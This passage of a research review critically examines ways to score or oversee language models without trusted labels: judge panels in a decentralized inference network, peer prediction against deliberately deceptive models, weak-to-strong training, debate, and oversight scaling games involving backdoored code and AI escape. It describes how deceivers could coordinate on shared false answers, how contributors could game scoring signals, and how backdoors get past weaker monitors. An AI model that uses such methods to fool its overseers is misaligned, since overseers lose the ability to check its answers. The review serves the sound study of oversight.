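To test the scheme, Tian and colleagues had five language models, with 1.1 to 3.8 billion parameters, answer 200 questions about Wikipedia passages and summarise 200 news articles. Five judge models, with about 22 to 184 million parameters, scored the 2,000 answers. Each of the 5,000 simulated rounds drew one answer at random and, by default, three of the five judges. The researchers measured an answer's true quality by how many words it shared with a reference answer written by a person.

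Three of the judges had correlations of 0.73 to 0.754 with this measure, and a fourth had a correlation of 0.39. The fifth, a version of the DeBERTa model, had a correlation of -0.487, so it tended to give better answers lower scores.

This version had learned to decide whether one text follows from another, which is a different task from grading. The network may also have used the wrong output from the model. Sentence Transformers' *Natural Language Inference*, a software guide, shows that models of this type produce three scores, for contradiction, entailment and neutrality. If the network used the contradiction score as a quality score, the best answers would get the lowest marks.

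The backwards judge earned about 0.50 per job, while the other four earned about 0.90. Most of that gap was a penalty for being slow. On agreement alone, it would have earned about 0.79. *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier simulation in which a judge with a correlation of -0.24 earned almost as much as the best judge, 0.83 against 0.86. It did so by being fast and staying fairly close to a combined score that included its own. The paper suggests that the scheme favors diversity among judges, but nothing in the formula rewards diversity.

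When one judge is this bad, how the network combines the scores matters a lot. The mean of all five scores correlated with quality at 0.581, while the median reached 0.748, almost as high as the best single judge. A backwards judge shifts the mean on every answer but has much less effect on the middle score. The median worked because most of the judges were good. If three of the five had scored backwards, the median would usually have followed them, just as Dawid and Skene's method follows a majority with a shared error.

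In *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) then tested whether agreement among the judges indicates quality, using the same number of answers to the same kinds of task. Agreement had a correlation of -0.384 with quality, so the judges tended to agree more about worse answers. This may be because the backwards judge contradicts the others most sharply when an answer is good. Removing agreement and another misleading signal from a composite score raised its correlation with quality from 0.513 to 0.760. However, the researchers needed reference answers to identify the misleading signals, and they measured the improvement on the same set of answers.

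### When most judges attack

In the January 2026 simulations, Tian and colleagues also replaced some honest judges with attackers. The table shows how contributors' average reward changed when 80% of the judges were malicious.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Trust-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every score by a fixed amount | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |
| Lower every score by a fixed amount | -52.1% | -57.2% | -52.2% |
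| Add random noise | -1.1% | -0.5% | -1.1% |
| Make occasional large changes in either direction | -2.2% | -0.8% | -2.2% |

The median did worse than the mean when attackers all pushed scores in the same direction. With four attackers among five judges, every panel of three contains at least two attackers. Suppose all three judges would honestly score an answer 6, but two are attackers and score it 9. The honest score pulls the mean down to 8, but the median is 9. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores, which leaves only the middle one on a panel of three, so it gave the same results as the median. Trust weights made almost no difference.

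Random noise looks harmless in the table partly because overpayments and underpayments cancel out when averaged. The network could still have paid individual contributors the wrong amounts.

No way of combining scores can be expected to work when 80% of the judges are malicious, but small panels are vulnerable even when most judges are honest. If two of the five judges are malicious, both will sit on three of the ten possible panels of three, so they can control the median on 30% of jobs. Using all five judges would prevent this, but each job would need five scores instead of three.

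Judges also earn less on larger panels under this formula. They earned 0.94 on average when they worked alone and 0.81 when all five scored the same answer. A judge working alone always agrees with the combined score, because that score is its own, so the formula rewards it for agreement even though no other judge has checked the answer.

### Judges with the answer key

All these correlations depend on what the judges received, which the papers describe differently. In the 2025 paper, Tian and colleagues first write that judges score the question and the answer, then that they compare the answer with the reference. When they described the experiment in January 2026, they wrote that the judges compared each answer with the reference. In a June 2026 follow-up, they confirmed that all five of these judges needed reference answers.

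The judge in this experiment had a reference answer, which a live network would not have. With the reference, the judge only needs to tell whether two texts are similar, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a small model can recognise a good answer from a larger one. The correlations are also partly a result of the design, because the quality measure compares the same two texts.

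Word overlap is a crude measure of quality in any case. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference answer is "Santa Clara". The correct reply "The game took place in Santa Clara, California" has seven words once the scorer drops "the", and two of them match. Its precision is 2/7 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.44. The wrong reply "Santa Monica" has one matching word out of two and scores 0.50.

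In the 2025 experiment, the results depended heavily on the measure used. The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with word overlap but only 0.29 with ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a larger language model. The two measures also ranked contributors differently. Two models scored below the smallest contributor on word overlap but above it in GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

### Judges without the answer key

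For the June 2026 follow-up, the team trained three judges, with 10 million, 22 million and 184 million parameters, to score an answer given only the question and the answer itself. The team trained them first on a large public collection of AI ratings, then on 1,400 examples that GPT-4o-mini had labelled. On 300 test answers, the correlation between a judge's scores and word overlap was 0.747 for the largest judge, 0.676 for the middle one and 0.472 for the smallest.

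The largest judge was another version of DeBERTa. On the same test, the version that scored backwards had a correlation of -0.363, even though it had the reference answers. Its failure therefore came from unsuitable training or use, not from its size. Because two judges of similar size can differ this much, the ratio of a judge's size to a contributor's is a poor guide to the capability gap between them.

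The new judge also did better than the best judge with reference answers, which reached 0.647 on this test, but the margins of error overlap. The test may also have been too easy. The 300 answers were not evenly divided among the five contributors, which suggests that the team held out individual answers instead of whole questions. If so, the judge may have trained on other models' answers to the same questions.

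It also succeeded on only one task. The correlation was 0.830 on questions but only 0.199 on summaries. The researchers mainly blame the word-overlap measure, since two good summaries can use quite different words. That is plausible, but the judge may also have been bad at assessing summaries. Deciding between these explanations would require a better measure of quality, such as careful human ratings.

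The follow-up also offers some support for spot checks. The team supplied reference answers in 5% of simulated rounds and let an automatic method adjust the weights of the signals in a composite score. The method raised the weight of similarity in meaning from 1 to 4.7 and cut the weight of agreement among judges from 1 to 0.25. A few reference answers were enough to reveal that agreement was misleading, which the judges' scores alone could not have shown.

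### From recorded answers to a live market

The simulated attackers followed fixed scripts, such as adding the same amount to every score. Real attackers could study the payment rule, keep their scores just close enough to the combined score to remain trusted, or register many judges under different names.

DGrid also has a commercial interest in the results. It says it sold more than $23 million of memberships in the first half of 2026, according to *DGrid's AI Routing Experiment*, a review by the blockchain security firm CertiK. CertiK concludes that the evidence for Proof of Quality supports "a technical experiment, not a production conclusion". DGrid has published its code and data, but no figures on what share of live requests it checks, how often it catches bad answers or how often it wrongly flags good ones.

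The contributors in the simulations could not adapt, because the researchers recorded their answers before calculating any rewards. In a live network, contributors would look for whatever raises their scores. One signal the team tested in June measured an answer's relevance to the question, and its correlation with quality was -0.364. Answers that restate the question at length could produce this pattern, since they look relevant but share a smaller proportion of their words with a short reference answer. A contributor paid according to that signal could earn more by repeating the question.

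## Peer prediction used to score and train language models

A judge in Proof of Quality has to rate an answer's quality, which a small model may not be able to do. In peer prediction, the small model instead predicts what another model will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used such predictions to score and train larger models without ground truth.

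Lehmann advises against using peer prediction in science, policy or business yet, mainly because participants don't understand how their reports determine their pay. Language models avoid this problem because training adjusts them towards whatever scores well, whether or not they understand the scoring rule.

### Paying for a better prediction

*Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) presents the underlying scheme, designed for three people. Suppose Ana and Ben each grade an essay. Carl, the expert, predicts Ben's grade twice, once before seeing Ana's grade and once after. Ben is the target and Ana is the source, who earns more the better Carl's second prediction is. Ana and Ben swap roles at random, so both have a reason to be honest. Carl's pay depends on a strictly proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability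 he gave to Ben's actual grade.

Qiu and colleagues put language models in all three roles. For each source, target and expert,

score of source = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) - log P(target's answer),

where P is the probability the expert assigns. A model's total is the sum of these scores over all targets and experts. If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.25 to 0.50, the source earns log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability falls from 0.25 to 0.10, the source loses 0.92.

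The answers are passages of reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words, and the expert calculates the probability of the target's exact text. In the paper's example, a question about the law of evidence, the expert assigned one model's answer a log probability of -309.0 without a second model's answer as input and -325.4 with it. The second model lost 16.4 points because its answer made the prediction worse.

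The average gain in log probability is called mutual information, and it measures how much one answer reveals about another. Suppose again that half of all work is good and that Ana and Ben are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Before hearing from Ana, Carl gives Ben a 50% chance of saying "good". If Ana says "good", Carl raises this to 68%. Ana averages a gain of 0.07 if she reports honestly and a loss of 0.21 if she reports the opposite. If everyone always says "good", Carl is already certain of Ben's answer, so nobody earns anything.

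Reporting something easy to observe, such as an essay's length, can still earn more than honest work. If Ana and Ben both report length and Carl can't see the essays, he can predict Ben's report exactly from Ana's, and she earns 0.69. She would earn nothing if Carl could see the lengths beforehand. In the experiments, the expert model is given the question and three of the target's earlier answers, so it can account for some of the target's habits. It can't account for a mistake that the models share on a new question without information that they share it.

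### What the theorems assume

The first theorem in Qiu and colleagues' paper assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Under that assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives the participants a higher reward. The proof uses the fact that altering an answer without new information can't make it more informative about anyone else's answer.

Participants who all swap their labels earn as much as honest ones, as they do under the multi-task rule. Schoenebeck and Yu cite a proof that no scheme can avoid this if the payer doesn't know the prior.

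The theorem also states that honesty gives the experts their highest reward, but the proof covers only participants, and the claim about experts is false. If every participant always gives the same answer, an expert can predict it with certainty and score log 1 = 0, the maximum. Honest answers are less predictable, so an expert scores below 0 on them. Schoenebeck and Yu guarded against this by subtracting three times the first prediction's score from the source's reward, which makes the three rewards add up to twice the gain in log probability. Qiu and colleagues subtract that score only once, to make the scores more stable. As a result, the combined reward of participants and experts is highest when the answers are uninformative. This didn't affect their experiments, because they didn't train the experts. It would matter if developers rewarded experts, as the paper proposes doing when even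 weak models can't be trusted.

The second theorem drops the assumption of a shared prior. It assumes instead that participants and experts draw their priors independently from one population, that one answer can change the probability of another by only a limited amount, and that any two agents' probabilities for the same answer differ by at most a bounded factor. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then very likely to be an approximate equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying.

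The required pool can be large. Suppose the probabilities differ by at most a factor of 2.7, the tolerated gain from lying is 0.1 (more than Ana's whole average payment above), and the guarantee has to hold 95% of the time. One term in the formula for the pool size is then about 7,700. The true requirement may be much lower, but the deception experiments used 2 to 16 participants and often a single expert, so the theorem can't explain their results.

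A very small expert also isn't a plausible member of the same population as the models it scores. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues say that the expert must share the participants' prior and reason correctly from it, and that human overseers would not qualify. They also say that a model has no incentive to reveal information if it can tell that no other model has it. They suggest using a large and varied group, so that no model can be sure it alone has the information, but they call this a heuristic and not a robust solution. This approach is least likely to work for the strongest model in a group, which is the one an overseer most needs to check.

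### Retraining a model that had learned to deceive

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, science, law and general knowledge. They had correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they collected new answers from several participants, including some instructed to deceive, and had a single expert with 135 million parameters score them. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a question, and training on 120,000 such pairs made the model favour answers like the higher-scoring one.

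The model's original accuracy was 50.8%.

| Length of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The paper reports that retraining recovered most of the loss, though half to three-fifths is more accurate. The gains had nearly stopped by halfway through, so more retraining would probably not have closed the gap. The 135-million-parameter expert still worked better than direct judging, in which a model grades each answer from 1 to 10, even when the direct judge had 7 billion parameters.

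Qiu and colleagues conclude that the method withstands optimization pressure, but their experiment applied little. They scored a fixed set of answers in advance and never scored the answers the model produced during retraining. So the model, unlike a miner, couldn't try out ways to fool the expert.

The retraining also restored an ability that the model had shown before. The same training had little effect on ordinary models that had not been trained to deceive. The experiment is therefore evidence that a weak expert can help undo dishonesty, but not that it can teach a stronger model to answer questions the model previously got wrong.

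### Scoring honest and deceptive models

In the evaluation experiments, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of the same model to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. A second pass removed any caveats that might reveal the deception. The participants were copies of models with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

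The researchers then measured how well each answer's score predicted whether its author was honest. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked at size ratios above 100 to 1. In this experiment, only the 27-billion-parameter model paired with the smallest expert exceeded that ratio, at 200 to 1. Adding participants also helped, though the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of participants.

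Detecting deception differs from recognising correct answers, since an honest model can be wrong. Qiu and colleagues compared scores with correctness, using participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and found low correlations.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | -0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | -0.02 |
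| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | -0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | -0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with the three smallest models, and direct judging did better with the three largest. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The paper attributes the low correlations between score and correctness to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That explains little of the shortfall, because normally distributed scores that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.80. It also can't explain why the correlation was negative with the 7-billion-parameter expert.

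Scores appear to track accuracy better when averaged over whole subjects. Across domains, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and -0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. These are also subjects where wrong answers vary and correct reasoning tends to converge.

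### Does a wider gap really help?

The paper explains its most surprising result with a courtroom analogy. The expert is a juror who must predict what a defendant will say, with help from an informant. A capable juror can work out the answer alone and gains little from the informant. A weak juror relies heavily on the informant, so good information helps a lot and bad information hurts a lot, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

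This is plausible as long as the juror can use the information. A juror who understood none of it could only notice which words appear in both statements. The analogy doesn't show how weak an expert can be before that happens.

If an expert reasons correctly from the same background information in both cases, one model's answer helps it predict a second model's answer exactly as much as the second's helps it predict the first's. Such an expert would therefore give both models the same score, even if one is honest and the other lies. Yet Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction often distinguished an honest model from a single deceptive one. That success must come from the expert's imperfections or from details of the scoring, and the theorems don't establish when either will favour honesty. For example, the published algorithm also rewards a model for helping the expert predict that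 model's own answer. The expert can copy an answer it sees, so a model earns this reward for any answer that was hard to predict, whether true or false.

Tests with two participants show no consistent advantage for small experts. The table gives the share of questions on which a model's honest copy outscored its deceptive copy. The first column of results covers one participant, Qwen2.5-7B, and the second averages six participants of 0.36 to 7 billion parameters.

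| Expert | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 77% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74% | 74% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 67% | 62% |

The two largest experts were the same size, but one was the best on average and the other was 12 points worse. Size is therefore a poor proxy for capability here, as it was for the two DeBERTa judges in the Proof of Quality experiments. The 3-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B above the honest copy more often than not. It favoured the honest copy for the other five participants, though sometimes only barely.

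With the smallest experts, scores separated honesty from deception better when the participants were larger. But the larger participants also answered questions better. An honest answer from a very small model is often wrong, so it may look much like a deceptive one. Honesty could therefore be easier to detect in strong models, whatever the size of the expert.

Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best. That is sensible, but it reintroduces the need for ground truth, and an expert that does well on tasks people can check may not do well on harder ones.

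Most of the deceivers in these experiments were also following an instruction to lie. In a more realistic test with the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained with human feedback, the researchers found a similar advantage for small experts. Chandna and colleagues later showed that this model's training had departed from ordinary practice, but its misleading answers did come from training, not from a prompt. However, it had learned to persuade human raters and had never faced a peer prediction score. No experiment in the paper tests the expert against a model that had learned to exploit it.

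### When deceivers are no longer a minority

The method doesn't depend on an honest majority in every case. To test whether the results came from the expert rewarding answers that resembled those of a mostly honest group, Qiu and colleagues used participants from three model families, with as many deceptive models as honest ones. Small experts kept their advantage. Similarity between answers could still matter, because honest models tend to converge on one right answer while deceptive models can choose among many wrong ones.

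The researchers then varied the number of deceivers among four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but the results varied by subject when there were three.

A second comparison with the small expert measured what a single copy would gain or lose by switching to deception while the others kept their answers. On average it would have lost, no matter how many of the others were deceptive.

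These deceivers didn't coordinate their lies, and the theorems cover only a participant who lies alone. Suppose three of the four models give the same false answer. Each false answer then helps the expert predict two others, while the honest model's answer may help predict none. Copies of one model could settle on the same false answer without communicating, because they all rate it the most convincing. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues again propose large, varied groups as a heuristic.

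### Mistakes that everyone shares

Models can also agree on a falsehood without lying. The slides by Qiu and colleagues include a puzzle in which a circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people say that the small circle turns three times, but it turns four times, because travelling around the large circle adds a turn. The question appeared in a 1982 US college entrance test, and the test's writers got the answer wrong.

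People who know the answer to a puzzle is four can often guess that others will say three, while people who answer three are unlikely to predict that others will say four. An early version of the scheme used this difference by asking each participant to predict the other's answer, but nothing stopped participants from lying. The researchers considered rewarding participants for being hard to predict, but a participant could then predict honestly and answer the puzzle at random.

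The final version collects only answers and has the expert make the predictions. Suppose the correct answer is "four", but "three" is a common mistake that the expert doesn't account for. The expert initially assigns a 40% chance that the target will say "three". It raises this to 80% after seeing another model say "three" and lowers it to 10% after seeing "four". If the target does say "three", the model that answered "three" scores 0.69 and the one that correctly answered "four" scores −1.39. A correct answer that also explained the common mistake might score better, if the expert could follow the explanation.

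### Rewarding text that reveals something new

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to written reviews of products and research papers. A language model predicts one reviewer's text from another's, and the first reviewer earns more when the prediction is better. If the model's predictions are accurate enough, honest and careful reviewing is approximately an equilibrium.

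A review that only restates the paper's summary could also help to predict other reviews. A second version of the scheme therefore gives the predictor a synopsis first, so that repeating it doesn't improve the prediction. This version penalised machine-written reviews more effectively than the simpler one. It works like choosing separate essays of the same length under the multi-task rule, and it has the same limit. It removes only the easy information in the synopsis, so two reviewers who independently repeat the same false criticism would still help to predict each other's reviews.

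### Training a model against its own responses

Multiple responses from one model can also serve as the crowd. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, sampled many responses to a true-or-false question, with the user's opinion included in the prompt. Each response included an answer and a prediction of what share of the group would answer "true". The researchers scored the responses with the Bayesian truth serum and trained the model to favour those that scored above the group's average.

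After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method worked about as well as training on the correct answers, but it used considerably more computing than the other remedies for sycophancy the researchers tried. When they stopped scoring the predictions, the improvement disappeared.

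Mytsyk and colleagues also tried three related schemes. The peer truth serum, which gives a larger reward for matching a rare answer and needs no predictions, also reduced sycophancy. Two versions of a truth serum for small groups did not. They conjecture that the larger reward for rarer answers is what reduces sycophancy, but they tested only four schemes on one dataset.

This method suits sycophancy because a sycophantic model often has the right answer but replaces it with one that pleases the user. The theory treats the model's own belief as the truth, even if that belief is wrong. Suppose 90% of the responses repeat a myth, the rest give the correct answer, and every response predicts that 80% will repeat the myth. The myth is more common than predicted, so it scores 0.12 while the correct answer scores -0.69, and training would strengthen the myth. If every response repeats the myth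 and predicts that all the others will, they all score zero and training changes nothing.

Rewarding the majority answer directly is even riskier, because it amounts to output agreement. Mytsyk and colleagues cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026), who found that combining answers by polling did not consistently improve accuracy and could amplify shared misconceptions.

### Labels that predict one another

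*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applies mutual prediction to a whole set of labels instead of a group of answers. The aim is to draw out what a model learned from its original training on text, before anyone has trained it for the task. Its method, internal coherence maximization, has a version for large datasets that works as follows:

1. The model labels every example, for instance by marking proposed solutions as right or wrong.
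2. A program removes contradictions. Two different answers to the same sum, for example, can't both be right.
3. The program splits the examples into several parts, trains the model on all but one part, and has it relabel the part it didn't see. It does this for each part in turn and removes any new contradictions.
4. The model trains on the revised labels, and the process repeats from the third step.

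One method keeps a label if the model can predict it from the other labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method, debate and some related techniques have matched the accuracy of training on correct labels. It argues that they work because they all search for behaviour that is jointly likely under the original model. A set of labels that follows a familiar rule has a shorter description, given what the model has already learned, than a random set does.

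The original model helps with the problem of swapped labels. Marking every true statement "false" is as consistent as marking it "true", but the original model was trained on a lot of text that uses these words in their usual senses, so it should assign the normal labels a higher probability. Peer prediction scores alone give no reason to prefer the normal labels.

But the method can choose labels that follow a familiar rule other than truth. Suppose the examples are popular beliefs, some of them myths, and the labels mark as true whatever most people believe. Those labels don't contradict one another, and a model that has often read the myths can predict them easily. If it predicts them better than the correct labels, the method will choose those labels.

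## Weak judges in scalable oversight experiments

Peer prediction and internal coherence maximization are designed to work without trusted labels. Other researchers use labels from a weak judge and measure how much a strong model can learn from them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small models in place of human overseers.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

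The researchers trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. To find out how well the large model could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. Their measure is

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy - small model's accuracy) / (copy's accuracy - small model's accuracy).

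If the small model is right 60% of the time, the copy 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only imitated the small model would recover none of it.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Often over 50% for the largest students, but about 25% with the smallest supervisor | Reinforcing the student's confidence in its own answers, which raised 25% to nearly 80% |
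| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Nothing closed most of the gap |

Students can outperform their supervisors because they have often learned the relevant concept already, and the labels only need to indicate which concept is wanted. Suppose a judge mislabels one answer in five at random. The student can't predict those mistakes, so the rule that best fits the labels is the correct one. But if the judge calls every long answer good and every short one bad, length fits the labels perfectly, and the student can learn that instead. In early tests by Burns and colleagues, students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. Errors that come from judging by features that are easy to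 produce, such as length, are therefore especially damaging to this method.

Large students copied some of their supervisors' errors, though fewer than small students did. When the gap was wide, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point required ground-truth labels.

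The student models had also been trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included examples of people doing these tasks well. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out. The method did worst at predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers train chatbots.

Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) kept the same three training steps and the same measure. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) added theoretical limits on the student's errors. These limits depend on the supervisor's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. The paper also warns against training the student for too long. For tasks with numerical outputs, it proves that under certain assumptions the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A developer can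 measure this disagreement without ground truth, but checking the assumptions is harder.

### Debate and consultancy

A developer can try to help a weak judge instead of just accepting its labels. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks an answer. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question the model.

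*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges saw only their arguments, which were limited to 900 words in total. Software marked which quotations came from the story. Half the consultants had to defend the wrong answer, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have been right 50% of the time.

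| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Probably at least 89% |

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions and picking the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters. The debate result is encouraging because training a model on judges' decisions also rewards persuasion. But the researchers only selected among arguments and didn't train the debaters to win. Earlier training had also encouraged the models to be honest, which may have made it harder for them to defend wrong answers.

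Human judges who got a debate wrong mainly lacked information. The most common reason for their mistakes was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

### Missing information and missing skill

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps judges who lack skill. In three of their nine sets of questions, only the debaters could read a source article. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science, judges and debaters had the same material. Debate produced more accurate judgments than consultancy throughout, but it compared less favourably with judges answering alone. The table covers the text-only questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters.

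| Judge | Effect of debate when the judge lacks the article | Effect when both have the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | None | Harmful |
| GPT-3.5 | Helpful | Slightly helpful |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Helpful | No clear effect |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Helpful | Harmful |

Suppose Ana has to decide whether a character in a story lied, and she hasn't read the story. One debater quotes the character's promise, and the other quotes a later scene in which the character breaks it. Ana can understand both passages and knows they are genuine, so each debater gives her new evidence. Now suppose the debaters disagree about a step in a proof. Ana can already see the whole proof, and if she doesn't understand the step, two confident explanations of it may not help her decide who is right.

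Even in the first case, all four of Kenton and colleagues' judges did best when they read the article instead of relying on a debate. A later experiment also shows how much visible evidence helps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customers' requirements. The models could always see a review that exposed any error. They caught at least 99% of the errors, even when a recommendation came with a false claim that someone had checked the relevant requirement. However, longer accounts of the supposed checking made some models reject more correct recommendations. The worst-affected model rejected 96% of them, up from 58%. The experiment didn't test errors that the evidence didn't reveal.

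Kenton and colleagues also tried a more realistic version of consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it believes. The judges were just as likely to accept its wrong answers as its right ones. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more errors, though they also rejected somewhat more correct answers. Adding an opponent would therefore make training on the judges' decisions less likely to reinforce the model's mistakes.

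### Predicting success from the size of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how the chance of successful oversight falls as the capability gap grows. They had language models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. They rated each model's skill in each role and compared these ratings with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a rough measure of general ability.

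In their model, skill at a game stays flat until general ability reaches a minimum level, then rises in a straight line and levels off when players have mastered the game. The slope of the line shows how much each side gains from greater general ability.

| Game | Guard's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Calculated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the killer hidden among the players | Both sides, but guards gain more | 13.5% |
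| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | Judges only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change to a program | Both sides, but attackers gain more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | Mostly guards | 9.4% |

A model rated 400 points below another would win about 9% of their contests on Chatbot Arena. The percentages in the table describe nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail, because every step has to succeed.

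Intermediate models help a guard oversee a stronger opponent only if the game already favours guards. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, for guards and opponents alike. If the game gives guards a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents, a guard facing an opponent 400 points more able succeeds half of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. If the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed only 6% of the time.

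Debate has the highest figure, 51.7%, but that is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half of the time. In the other games, players who act at random almost never win. The researchers didn't run a chain of overseers, but calculated the percentages from lines fitted to single games. In the single backdoor games, even the strongest attackers got a backdoor past the weakest guards only about half of the time. More capable attackers succeeded more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

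Recchia and colleagues question the conclusion that better judges make debate more effective. The questions stayed equally difficult, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. To show that debate itself helps a judge who is less capable than the debaters, an experiment would need questions that get harder as the debaters improve.

### People who already know the model's answer

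A human overseer will often know the model's conclusion before checking it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may then make checking less effective. Half of the 192 participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. They did catch more of the model's mistakes, but that finding comes from an unplanned analysis.

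The researchers then hired 106 freelancers for a longer study. Each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they first saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right most of the time, and were then asked to research the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and the participants 74%. A group that also received research questions written by GPT-4 was right 73% of the time. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

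Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their results varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. This suggests that seeing the model's answer moved people's accuracy closer to the model's, whether they would have done better or worse alone. However, the group was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

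More effort probably wouldn't have solved the problem. The last 39 participants could earn $15 for every correct answer, yet those without the AI-written research questions still scored 74%. Other instructions also changed, so this result doesn't isolate the bonus's effect, but it is better evidence than the first experiment, where the £6 bonus was indirect.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. They found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

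### Consultants who settle their own disagreements

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two stronger models act as consultants and look for the crux, the specific point on which their disagreement depends. Either can adopt the other's answer, and they have up to five rounds to agree before a weaker judge decides.

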